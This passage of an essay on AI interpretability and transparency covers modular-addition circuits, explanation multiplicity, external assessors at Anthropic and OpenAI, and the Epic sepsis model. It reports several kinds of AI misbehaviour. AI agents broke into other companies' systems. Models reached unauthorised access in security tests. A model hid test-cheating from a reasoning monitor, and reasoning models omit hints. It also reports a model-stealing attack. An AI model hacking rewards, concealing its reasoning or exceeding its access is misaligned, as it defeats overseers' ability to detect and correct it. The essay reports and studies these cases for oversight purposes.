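They then fitted formulas to the weights, the neurons' activity and the final scores. The algorithm predicts ten patterns in the output weights, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, and these reproduce the weights with an error under 0.55%. The neurons' activity along the ten corresponding directions is close to the sines and cosines of *a* + *b* expected from the identities, which account for 93% to 98% of its variation. A weighted sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the final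 scores.

A formula can fit well and still describe something the network doesn't use. The researchers therefore replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability.

| Change to the network | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Replace the final scores with the sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
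| Remove every other frequency from the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activity | 5.27 |

After the last change, the network does worse than it would by spreading the probability evenly over all 113 answers, which would give a loss of 4.73. The small improvements in the middle rows suggest that what the formulas leave out is mostly noise. The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers left the other 79 neurons unchanged. But they could run the network on all 12,769 possible inputs, which nobody can do with a language model, so no untested input could contradict their results.

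The account also explained earlier stages of training, which the team had not used to develop it. At each of those stages, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how much worse it did without them. The network memorised its examples for about 1,400 passes, then gradually built the circular mechanism until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs hardly moved. That accuracy jumped when training removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls grokking the setting where such measurements have worked most completely. The measurements were possible only because the team already knew what the finished mechanism looked like, and they did not let the team predict when a jump would come.

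### The layer that nobody had explained

Nanda's team worked out the inputs and outputs of the layer of neurons. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that this does not explain how the neurons turn the inputs into the outputs. After Nanda's team, other researchers had established the layer's behaviour in a related network by feeding it every possible input and recording the outputs. Ashby's experimenter studies a sealed box in the same way, but these researchers could see every weight.

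Yip and colleagues explain the layer as a way of estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, as in school calculus. In their account, each neuron contributes one rectangle, and the total area under the curve is proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), the score the network needs. The estimate is off by only 3% to 5% when checked against every input.

They tested this explanation on 151 networks with a slightly different design from Nanda's, each trained from different random starting weights, and it fit some better than others. In 100 of the networks, every neuron they considered had the same main frequency on its input and output sides, as the explanation requires.

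Just over a year later, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, again offered a "full mechanistic interpretation", this time of a simpler network without attention. They say earlier work had not fully explained how the neurons' separate signals combine into an answer. Each neuron's signal is noisy, but neurons that share a frequency have evenly spread offsets, so their errors cancel as in a majority vote. He and colleagues also explain where the frequencies come from. Several compete within each neuron during training, and the random starting weights determine which one wins. Their account therefore reduces what Søgaard calls training-opacity as well as inference-opacity. However, most of their theory assumes neurons that square their input, and the neurons in their experiments do not.

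So "fully" in 2023 meant that the researchers could name the algorithm and show that the network depended on it, without necessarily being able to account for every step. Two later teams found substantial work left to do on one of the simplest networks studied.

### A clock or a pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a version of the network to add modulo 59, with its attention fixed so that it always gave the two numbers equal weight. It still placed the numbers on circles and got the answers right, but it seemed to use a different algorithm. They named the original algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

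The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), halfway from the centre to the rim. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find out which line the point is on. The score is the Clock's score multiplied by an extra factor:

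|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

For 9 and 5 the factor is 0.5, and the right answer still scores highest, with 0.5 against 0.43 for the next best. But 10 and 4, which also add up to 2, are directly opposite each other on the clock, so their midpoint is the centre and every candidate scores zero. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but some are close to it, and a network can compensate for one circle's weak spots by using others. When Zhong and colleagues left their Pizza network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, and the Clock network got 100%.

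In a Pizza network, but not in a Clock network, the extra factor should make the score of the right answer depend on how far apart the two inputs are. In a test of this prediction, the Pizza network measured 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85, on a scale from 0 (the distance determines the score) to 1 (the distance makes no difference). Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect Pizzas side by side.

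Someone who assumed from Nanda's paper that a near-identical network worked the same way would have predicted the wrong weak spots. This suggests that understanding one trained network does not mean understanding another, even if both do the same job perfectly.

Later work has disputed how different the two are. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including both of Zhong's. They also downloaded one of Zhong's own Clock networks and found the same disc of midpoints in the inputs to its neurons as in a Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

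If they are right, Nanda's account of the middle of the network needs correcting, even though its formulas fit well. A good fit is weaker evidence here than it seems. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the mathematical pattern for either algorithm accounts for 81% of the variation in data constructed to follow the other. Yip and colleagues found that the scores of their Pizza network fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula (0.98 against 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit). This happens because the neurons also carry a weaker signal at double the frequency, which compensates for the Pizza algorithm's weak spots.

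The argument is still unsettled. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* score between 0.976 and 0.990 on Zhong's distance test, which clearly classifies them as Clock networks. But the test measures outputs, and the disc is in the middle of the network, so both findings could be correct.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, avoid choosing between Clock and Pizza by describing the networks more abstractly. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies, for example, that 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The networks use a looser version of this idea, in which the neurons at each frequency pick out a group of likely answers and the right answer is where the groups overlap. Clock and Pizza are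 then two ways of carrying out the same plan, much as two programs can implement the same search procedure with different data structures. The description helps predict how many frequencies a network will need, but not which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

Moisescu-Pareja and Zhong disagree about which of two explanations is correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the field's usual tests can single out one explanation at all. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. It could also check for the first input without the second and for the second without the first,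 and return true if either check succeeds.

The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively. One common approach looks for a circuit, a part of the network that does the job by itself, and then interprets the neurons in it. The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all. The other approach starts with an algorithm and looks for places in the network that behave like its steps. Researchers change the activity there and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found that each fitted perfectly in at least one place, with 159 such places in total.

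The 45,500 explanations are less alarming than they sound, because the researchers ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and a part that can do the job alone isn't necessarily the part that does it in the whole network. The 159 are harder to dismiss, because those tests intervened on the network itself. However, XOR has only four possible inputs, and many explanations will pass a test with so few cases. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer valid explanations, but the median count from the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

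The evidence for the explanation is stronger for the addition network than for the XOR network, because the addition network has thousands of inputs and Nanda's team tested what happens when everything outside the explanation is removed. But the addition network is also much bigger, with 227,000 weights, and nobody could list all the rival explanations. The dispute over the Clock shows that the original tests did not rule out at least one serious rival.

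Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. That seems right for an engineer repairing a fault, who can use any explanation that leads to the repair. Having several possible explanations is less satisfactory when two people have to agree on what a model did.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested that situation on GPT-2 small, an early language model that is tiny by current standards. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer should be "Mary". Mahale ran one circuit-finding software library with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and turned each result into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Two statements chosen at random conflicted 73% of the time.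 The most common statement placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

This does not prove that GPT-2 has many equally true explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that results that change from run to run may come from noise or approximations that better methods would reduce. Some networks also do the same job twice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites parallel pathways in a larger language model that write the same answer, so two analysts could name different circuits and both be right. Mahale checked whether the circuits were interchangeable and found almost no relation between what they did. The study covers one model and one task, but if a company filed just one of these statements, its transparency claim would be much weaker than it appeared.

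### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to grade an explanation without asking whether it is the only one. The method uses the explanation to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation should give a shorter proof, a stronger guarantee or both.

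Their test case was a one-layer transformer that picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. It attends about 3.4 times as much to any number as to the number one below it, then copies the number it attends to most. They trained 151 such networks and tried 102 methods of proving how accurate each one was. The table gives rounded averages for three of these methods.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed | Numbers left unexplained |
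| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Use the network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use how it attends and copies | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column counts the values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely. The first row represents the method of the clerk in the bank example, who tabulates every output. Her method gives the strongest proof of the three, but it doesn't explain how the network works.

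The guarantee falls in the lower rows because a proof must assume that every part the explanation leaves out does as much harm as it could. In the real network the effects of these parts are small and mostly cancel, but without a reason why they cancel, the proof has to add the worst cases together. When the researchers simplified several parts at once, the guarantee could drop to almost nothing, although the network was as accurate as before. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for the cancellation.

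Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to their rectangles. They could prove only an upper bound on the error of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, which is more than ten times the error they measured. They say the bound is this loose because they don't completely understand the numerical integration. The method's most useful feature is that it gives an explanation no credit for the parts of the network it leaves out, however attractive the explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method rewards accuracy and simplicity together.

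It has not spread far beyond small networks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the main obstacle as having to write each proof by hand, and looks for a way around it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes a more modest approach, using a program called a solver to check whether a circuit matches a stated rule on every input in a declared range. If the circuit doesn't match, the solver returns a counterexample. The paper does not attempt to verify whole language models.

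### Whether inscrutability comes in degrees

The proofs support Rudin's view that there is a spectrum rather than a line between models people understand and models they don't. They also show that one scale is not enough. A page of trigonometry explains what the addition network does and why it works, so in that sense the network is no longer inscrutable. But the best proof built on Yip's explanation is loose, so a good part of the network is still inscrutable if understanding is measured by how tight a proof it yields.

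Whether a model is "understood" or "inscrutable" also depends on the question being asked. Checking whether the network adds correctly takes 12,769 runs and no understanding of how it works. Finding which frequencies it uses takes a Fourier transform. Why it uses those five and not others is a question about training, and He and colleagues have only recently offered an answer for a simpler network. Whether it uses the same algorithm as a similar network may have no answer until someone specifies how much detail counts.

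Whether a network's computation looks readable also depends on the method of analysis. Researchers who trained transformers to multiply modulo a number reported that the networks used all frequencies, with none of the tidy structure found in addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reanalyses multiplication using discrete logarithms, which relabel each number by the power of some fixed number that produces it. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 run 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. To multiply 4 by 5, we add their positions in that list, 4 and 5, to get 9. The list repeats after six entries, so the ninth entry is the same as the third, which is 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. The relabelling turns multiplication into addition on a clock, a structure that was hard to see with the numbers in their usual order.

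A network that looks inscrutable may therefore become readable under the right relabelling, and failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. But if there is no short reason why the small errors in Gross and colleagues' leftover noise cancel, better methods will not find one, and that part of the network will stay inscrutable.

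## A closed commercial model seen from four positions

Claude, the language model that Anthropic sells, can be a black box in all three senses at once. Anthropic withholds the weights and training data. Nobody, including the people who trained Claude, can follow its whole computation the way Nanda's team followed that of their addition network. Companies that build Claude into their own products treat it as a sealed component.

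How much an observer can learn about a closed model depends on their position. A user sees the model's answers and whatever Anthropic publishes. A developer pays for query access, and an outside assessor may work in Anthropic's office. Anthropic's own researchers can inspect the weights. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini have similar observers, though the companies differ in what they show each group.

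### What a user can read

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its apps (standing instructions that it places ahead of every conversation) and a specification of how it wants Claude to behave. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates this as industry-leading transparency. A user who finds that Claude avoids a topic can check the system prompt for an instruction to do so. But the specification only describes what Anthropic intended, so a user cannot tell from it whether the training succeeded.

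The most systematic measure of public disclosure is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third and latest edition of an index that began in 2023. (A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many uses.) The index gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators it meets, such as disclosing the size of its model or the sources of its data. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted a report on their main model, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers then gave the companies a chance to clarify.

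| Company | Model | Score out of 100 | Who prepared the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | IBM |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Writer |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | AI21 Labs |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Index researchers |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Google |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Amazon |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Index researchers |
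| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Meta |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Index researchers |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | Index researchers |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | Index researchers |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Index researchers |

The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, which Stanford University (2025) presents as a significant decline. It's hard to know how much of the fall is real, because the indicators also changed and companies were added. Rankings are a safer comparison. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose to the top, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

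Google and OpenAI scored zero for basic information about their models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed none of the key figures on energy, carbon or water. Anyone can download the weights of the Alibaba and DeepSeek models in the table, but both companies scored below Anthropic, which doesn't offer its weights for download. The Index measures how much a company discloses across its whole business, so a company could score 100 even if nobody understood its model.

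### What a developer can learn from queries

A developer can choose a version of Claude, write the system prompt and send the same question a thousand times with small changes. This is enough to test, say, whether changing the name on a job application changes Claude's assessment.

Queries can sometimes recover part of a withheld model, as they did with the bank's formula. The last step in a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a tiny model has two internal numbers, *p* and *q*, and gives three tokens the scores *p*, *q* and *p* + *q*. The third score is the sum of the other two for every prompt, so anyone who collects enough outputs can infer that the model computes them from only two numbers.

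In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted part of commercial models by querying them. They reconstructed lists of token scores from OpenAI's interface and counted how many independent numbers determined each list, finding 1,024 for a small model called ada and 2,048 for another called babbage. For less than $20, they also recovered the models' final layer of weights, up to a change of coordinates. OpenAI and Google then restricted their interfaces to make the attack harder. The final layer is a small part of a model and reveals little about how the model will behave, but this case shows that a company decides how much queries can reveal when it designs the interface.

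Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor needs more than query access. An auditor who can only query the model finds the failures that somebody thinks to look for. With white-box access, she can use gradients to find changes to a prompt that would push the model towards a harmful answer. She can also alter the model's internal activity directly, which may expose failures that only rare prompts would trigger. Safety training often suppresses an ability without removing it. If she can train the model a little further, she may bring the ability back and so learn that it was still there, which she could not reliably tell from queries.

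The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests, which help an auditor decide where to look.

Companies object that such access could expose their secrets. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues propose that the company run white-box tests on the auditor's behalf without releasing the weights, let her work in a secure room on its premises, or bind her to confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors.

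The case for white-box access is strong when the goal is to find faults, since an auditor who has it can still do everything that queries allow. She can also use gradients without understanding the model, as Pope argued in the dispute over the term "white box". Showing that a fault is absent is much harder. If she follows gradients for a month and finds nothing, she has better evidence than if she had spent the month sending queries, but in either case she can't rule out a failure that her search missed.

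### Assessors inside the companies

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models. Three outside researchers investigated, two of them from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

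In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its own arrangement on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may talk to them much as they would to a colleague, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The METR staff do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

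OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. The table compares them with the evaluators at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Company | Task | Control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve publication |
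| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
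| Goodfire | OpenAI | Internal activity, to monitor and debug training | Goodfire will publish some findings, but mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic also plans a level of access between SecureBio's and METR's, where evaluators get less information than METR but can publish without approval. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

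Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes further conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so.

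*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which Transluce, which published the announcement, accepts no payment. Its staff will see at least one internal-only model and the raw text of models' reasoning. The full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will read only about released models.

Several researchers complained that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The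 critics are right that the access falls short of the promise, since Transluce itself warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The comparison with Anthropic is less one-sided, though, by the standard that Casper and colleagues set. OpenAI's assessors may receive source code, training data and model checkpoints, according to the list quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Some of them may therefore examine a narrow question more closely than METR can at Anthropic, where it has no access to the architecture. METR's wide access to people and documents is better for checking whether a company keeps its promises, and Mowshowitz notes that none of OpenAI's four assessors has that task.

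Both companies choose their own assessors. A company that dislikes a report could decline to renew the arrangement, and the assessor will know that when writing the report.

### How withheld evidence changed a judgement

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a redacted public version and an internal version. In one chapter, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). It supports this by claiming that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm if a model did misbehave.

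Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the chapter for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version. They worked under older terms than the ones Anthropic announced that month, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

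The withheld examples weakened one of the reasons for the verdict but didn't reverse it. A member of the public who read only the redacted report could accept the same verdict and be too confident in the monitoring. That matters more as models improve, because an argument from limited capabilities will eventually stop working, and Anthropic would then have to rely more on its safeguards and alignment training.

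METR had used withheld text before. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed Anthropic's February report, drew on a version of the report with five passages that are missing from the public one.

In November, METR published two assessments, based on much deeper access, of how far AI is speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic explained that it was removing information that could help competitors.

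METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust. They may have to take more on trust as assessors get deeper access, because the most revealing evidence about a model is often the evidence a competitor would most want.

### Tracing a sum through Claude

Anthropic's researchers can record every number that Claude computes. To turn these numbers into an explanation, they developed attribution graphs, diagrams of how a model gets from one prompt to one answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time.

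A single neuron in a large model responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore train a second network to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a city or a number ending in 6.

They then run a prompt through the model and note which features are active. They hold fixed the attention pattern, which determines how the model moves information between words, and add an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Each feature's strength before any threshold is then a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph, and the researchers draw an arrow for each contribution. Suppose one earlier feature has a strength of 2 and a connection of 1.5, a second has a strength of 1 and a connection of −1, and the error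 term adds 0.5. The later feature then has a strength of 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5.

A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers delete the weak arrows, group similar features and label the groups by hand. They then suppress or strengthen one of the groups in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In the best-known example, the model adds 36 and 59. The graph shows two main paths. One uses the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

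The researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph shows no sign of carrying. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, while training separately gave it a way of doing sums that it cannot report. A user who asks Claude how it did a sum may therefore get a correct method for addition that is not the one Claude used.

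The features for "6 plus 9" also become active in very different texts, such as a journal citation where the model has to work out a date. Changing these features changes the answer in the predicted way, which is good evidence that the model uses them.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among the successes. Even a short prompt could take hours of human work. Without the error terms, the imitation predicted the same next word as the original model only about half the time. Because the graph holds the attention pattern fixed, it can't show why the model attended to one word and not another. The evidence is weaker than for the addition network in the previous section, where Nanda's team could test every input.

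Because the company studies mechanisms one prompt at a time, it is also left with far more model behaviour than anyone can read. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the open internet, and identified three cases of unauthorised access to other people's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The company found the fourth case because an outsider had asked for records, which suggests that outside assessors can help even if they are no cleverer than the company's staff.

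### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it is much faster than drawing a graph, and outsiders can do it too if the company allows it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. Unlike the schoolbook explanation of 36 + 59, which came after the answer, reasoning written beforehand can help produce the answer, but it may still leave out what mattered.

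Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Anyone relying on the written reasoning would usually have missed why the answer changed.

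Training can make the problem worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. Its reasoning often revealed the cheating, and a second model could detect it there. When the researchers added a penalty for such reasoning, the model still cheated often but learned to write reasoning that concealed it. Counting only the cheating visible in the reasoning would have suggested a great improvement. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid strong training pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

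Written reasoning also reveals less in some newer models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Written reasoning is still worth checking. Before Baker and colleagues added their penalty, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught more of the cheating than one that saw only its actions. If a model writes that it is about to cheat, that is strong evidence and somebody should investigate, but innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence of innocence, and it is becoming weaker.

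### From full explanations to useful readings

These changes help explain why Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced the attribution graphs, changed its priorities in December 2026. The team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. Lindsey, writing for the team, says it now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. A complete account of a model has proved difficult, and the company increasingly needs to catch misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and find its cause.

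Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Neel Nanda, who had led the decoding of the addition network, was among those who made the change.

The Anthropic team has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text. One of them, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts from a model's middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each internal value changed slightly. The researchers average these tables over many positions in texts. If strengthening a pattern of activity tends to make the word "Paris" more likely later, the lens translates that pattern as "Paris", even when the model never writes the word.

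The average includes some very noisy positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve on it by sorting the activity at each layer into clusters, computing a separate table for each cluster, and combining the tables with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They published the code, so outsiders can use the method on models with public weights, but not on Claude, because it needs internal activity that query access doesn't provide.

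Such a tool would suit a monitor that has to check millions of conversations, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. An engineer also learns much less from a reading of "Paris" than from an attribution graph, because the reading doesn't show how the model arrived at the concept or what it did with it. This may not matter for catching misbehaviour, since an engineer who reads "deceive the user" in a model's activity has reason to stop the model before anyone has worked out the mechanism.

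### What "transparent" could truthfully mean

Anthropic can truthfully call Claude transparent in the sense that it publishes its instructions and intentions for the model. But users still can't find out why they got a particular answer, even by asking Claude.

The company can truthfully offer developers a model that they can test. A developer who has run 5,000 job applications through one version of Claude knows how that version treated those applications, which may be all she needs. She should test again when she changes version.

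Anthropic can also claim that Claude is open to inspection, provided it says who can inspect it. METR can inspect a good deal, but not the architecture or customer data. For everyone else, the claim is in effect a recommendation to trust METR, and METR's statements about redactions help people decide how much to trust it. For Anthropic's own staff, "transparent" can mean that they are free to record and alter anything inside the model. They have explained some of what they recorded, but these explanations cover a fraction of what Claude does, and a complete explanation is no longer the team's main goal.

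## Components trusted without being read: a hospital sepsis alarm and black hole images

Most people who rely on a learned model never inspect it and have nobody like METR to inspect it for them. They use it as a sealed component and trust it because it seems to work. Hospital staff have used a sepsis alarm this way since 2018, and astronomers are considering something similar for the software that turns radio signals into pictures of black holes. Both groups can test the component without reading it, but many hospitals installed the alarm without testing it first.

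### An alarm in the records software

Sepsis is organ damage caused by a patient's severe reaction to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors find sepsis hard to recognise while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells the records software that many American hospitals use, released a model to predict it. The Epic Sepsis Model uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a score reaches it.

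The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a penalised logistic regression, meaning that training discourages large weights. Anyone with the formula could probably follow it, as with COMPAS. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters and says its customers have "complete transparency" into it. The model is still withheld from the public. For a nurse who gets an alert, it is a sealed component, whatever documents her hospital has on file.

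Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet. As with COMPAS, the AUC is the chance that someone with the outcome, here sepsis, scores higher than someone without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and three without it score 6, 3 and 2. The patient with sepsis scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 4 against 6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

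### What the Michigan study counted

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63.

They also counted alerts at a threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range. They report the number of sepsis cases, missed cases and alerts, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

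| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

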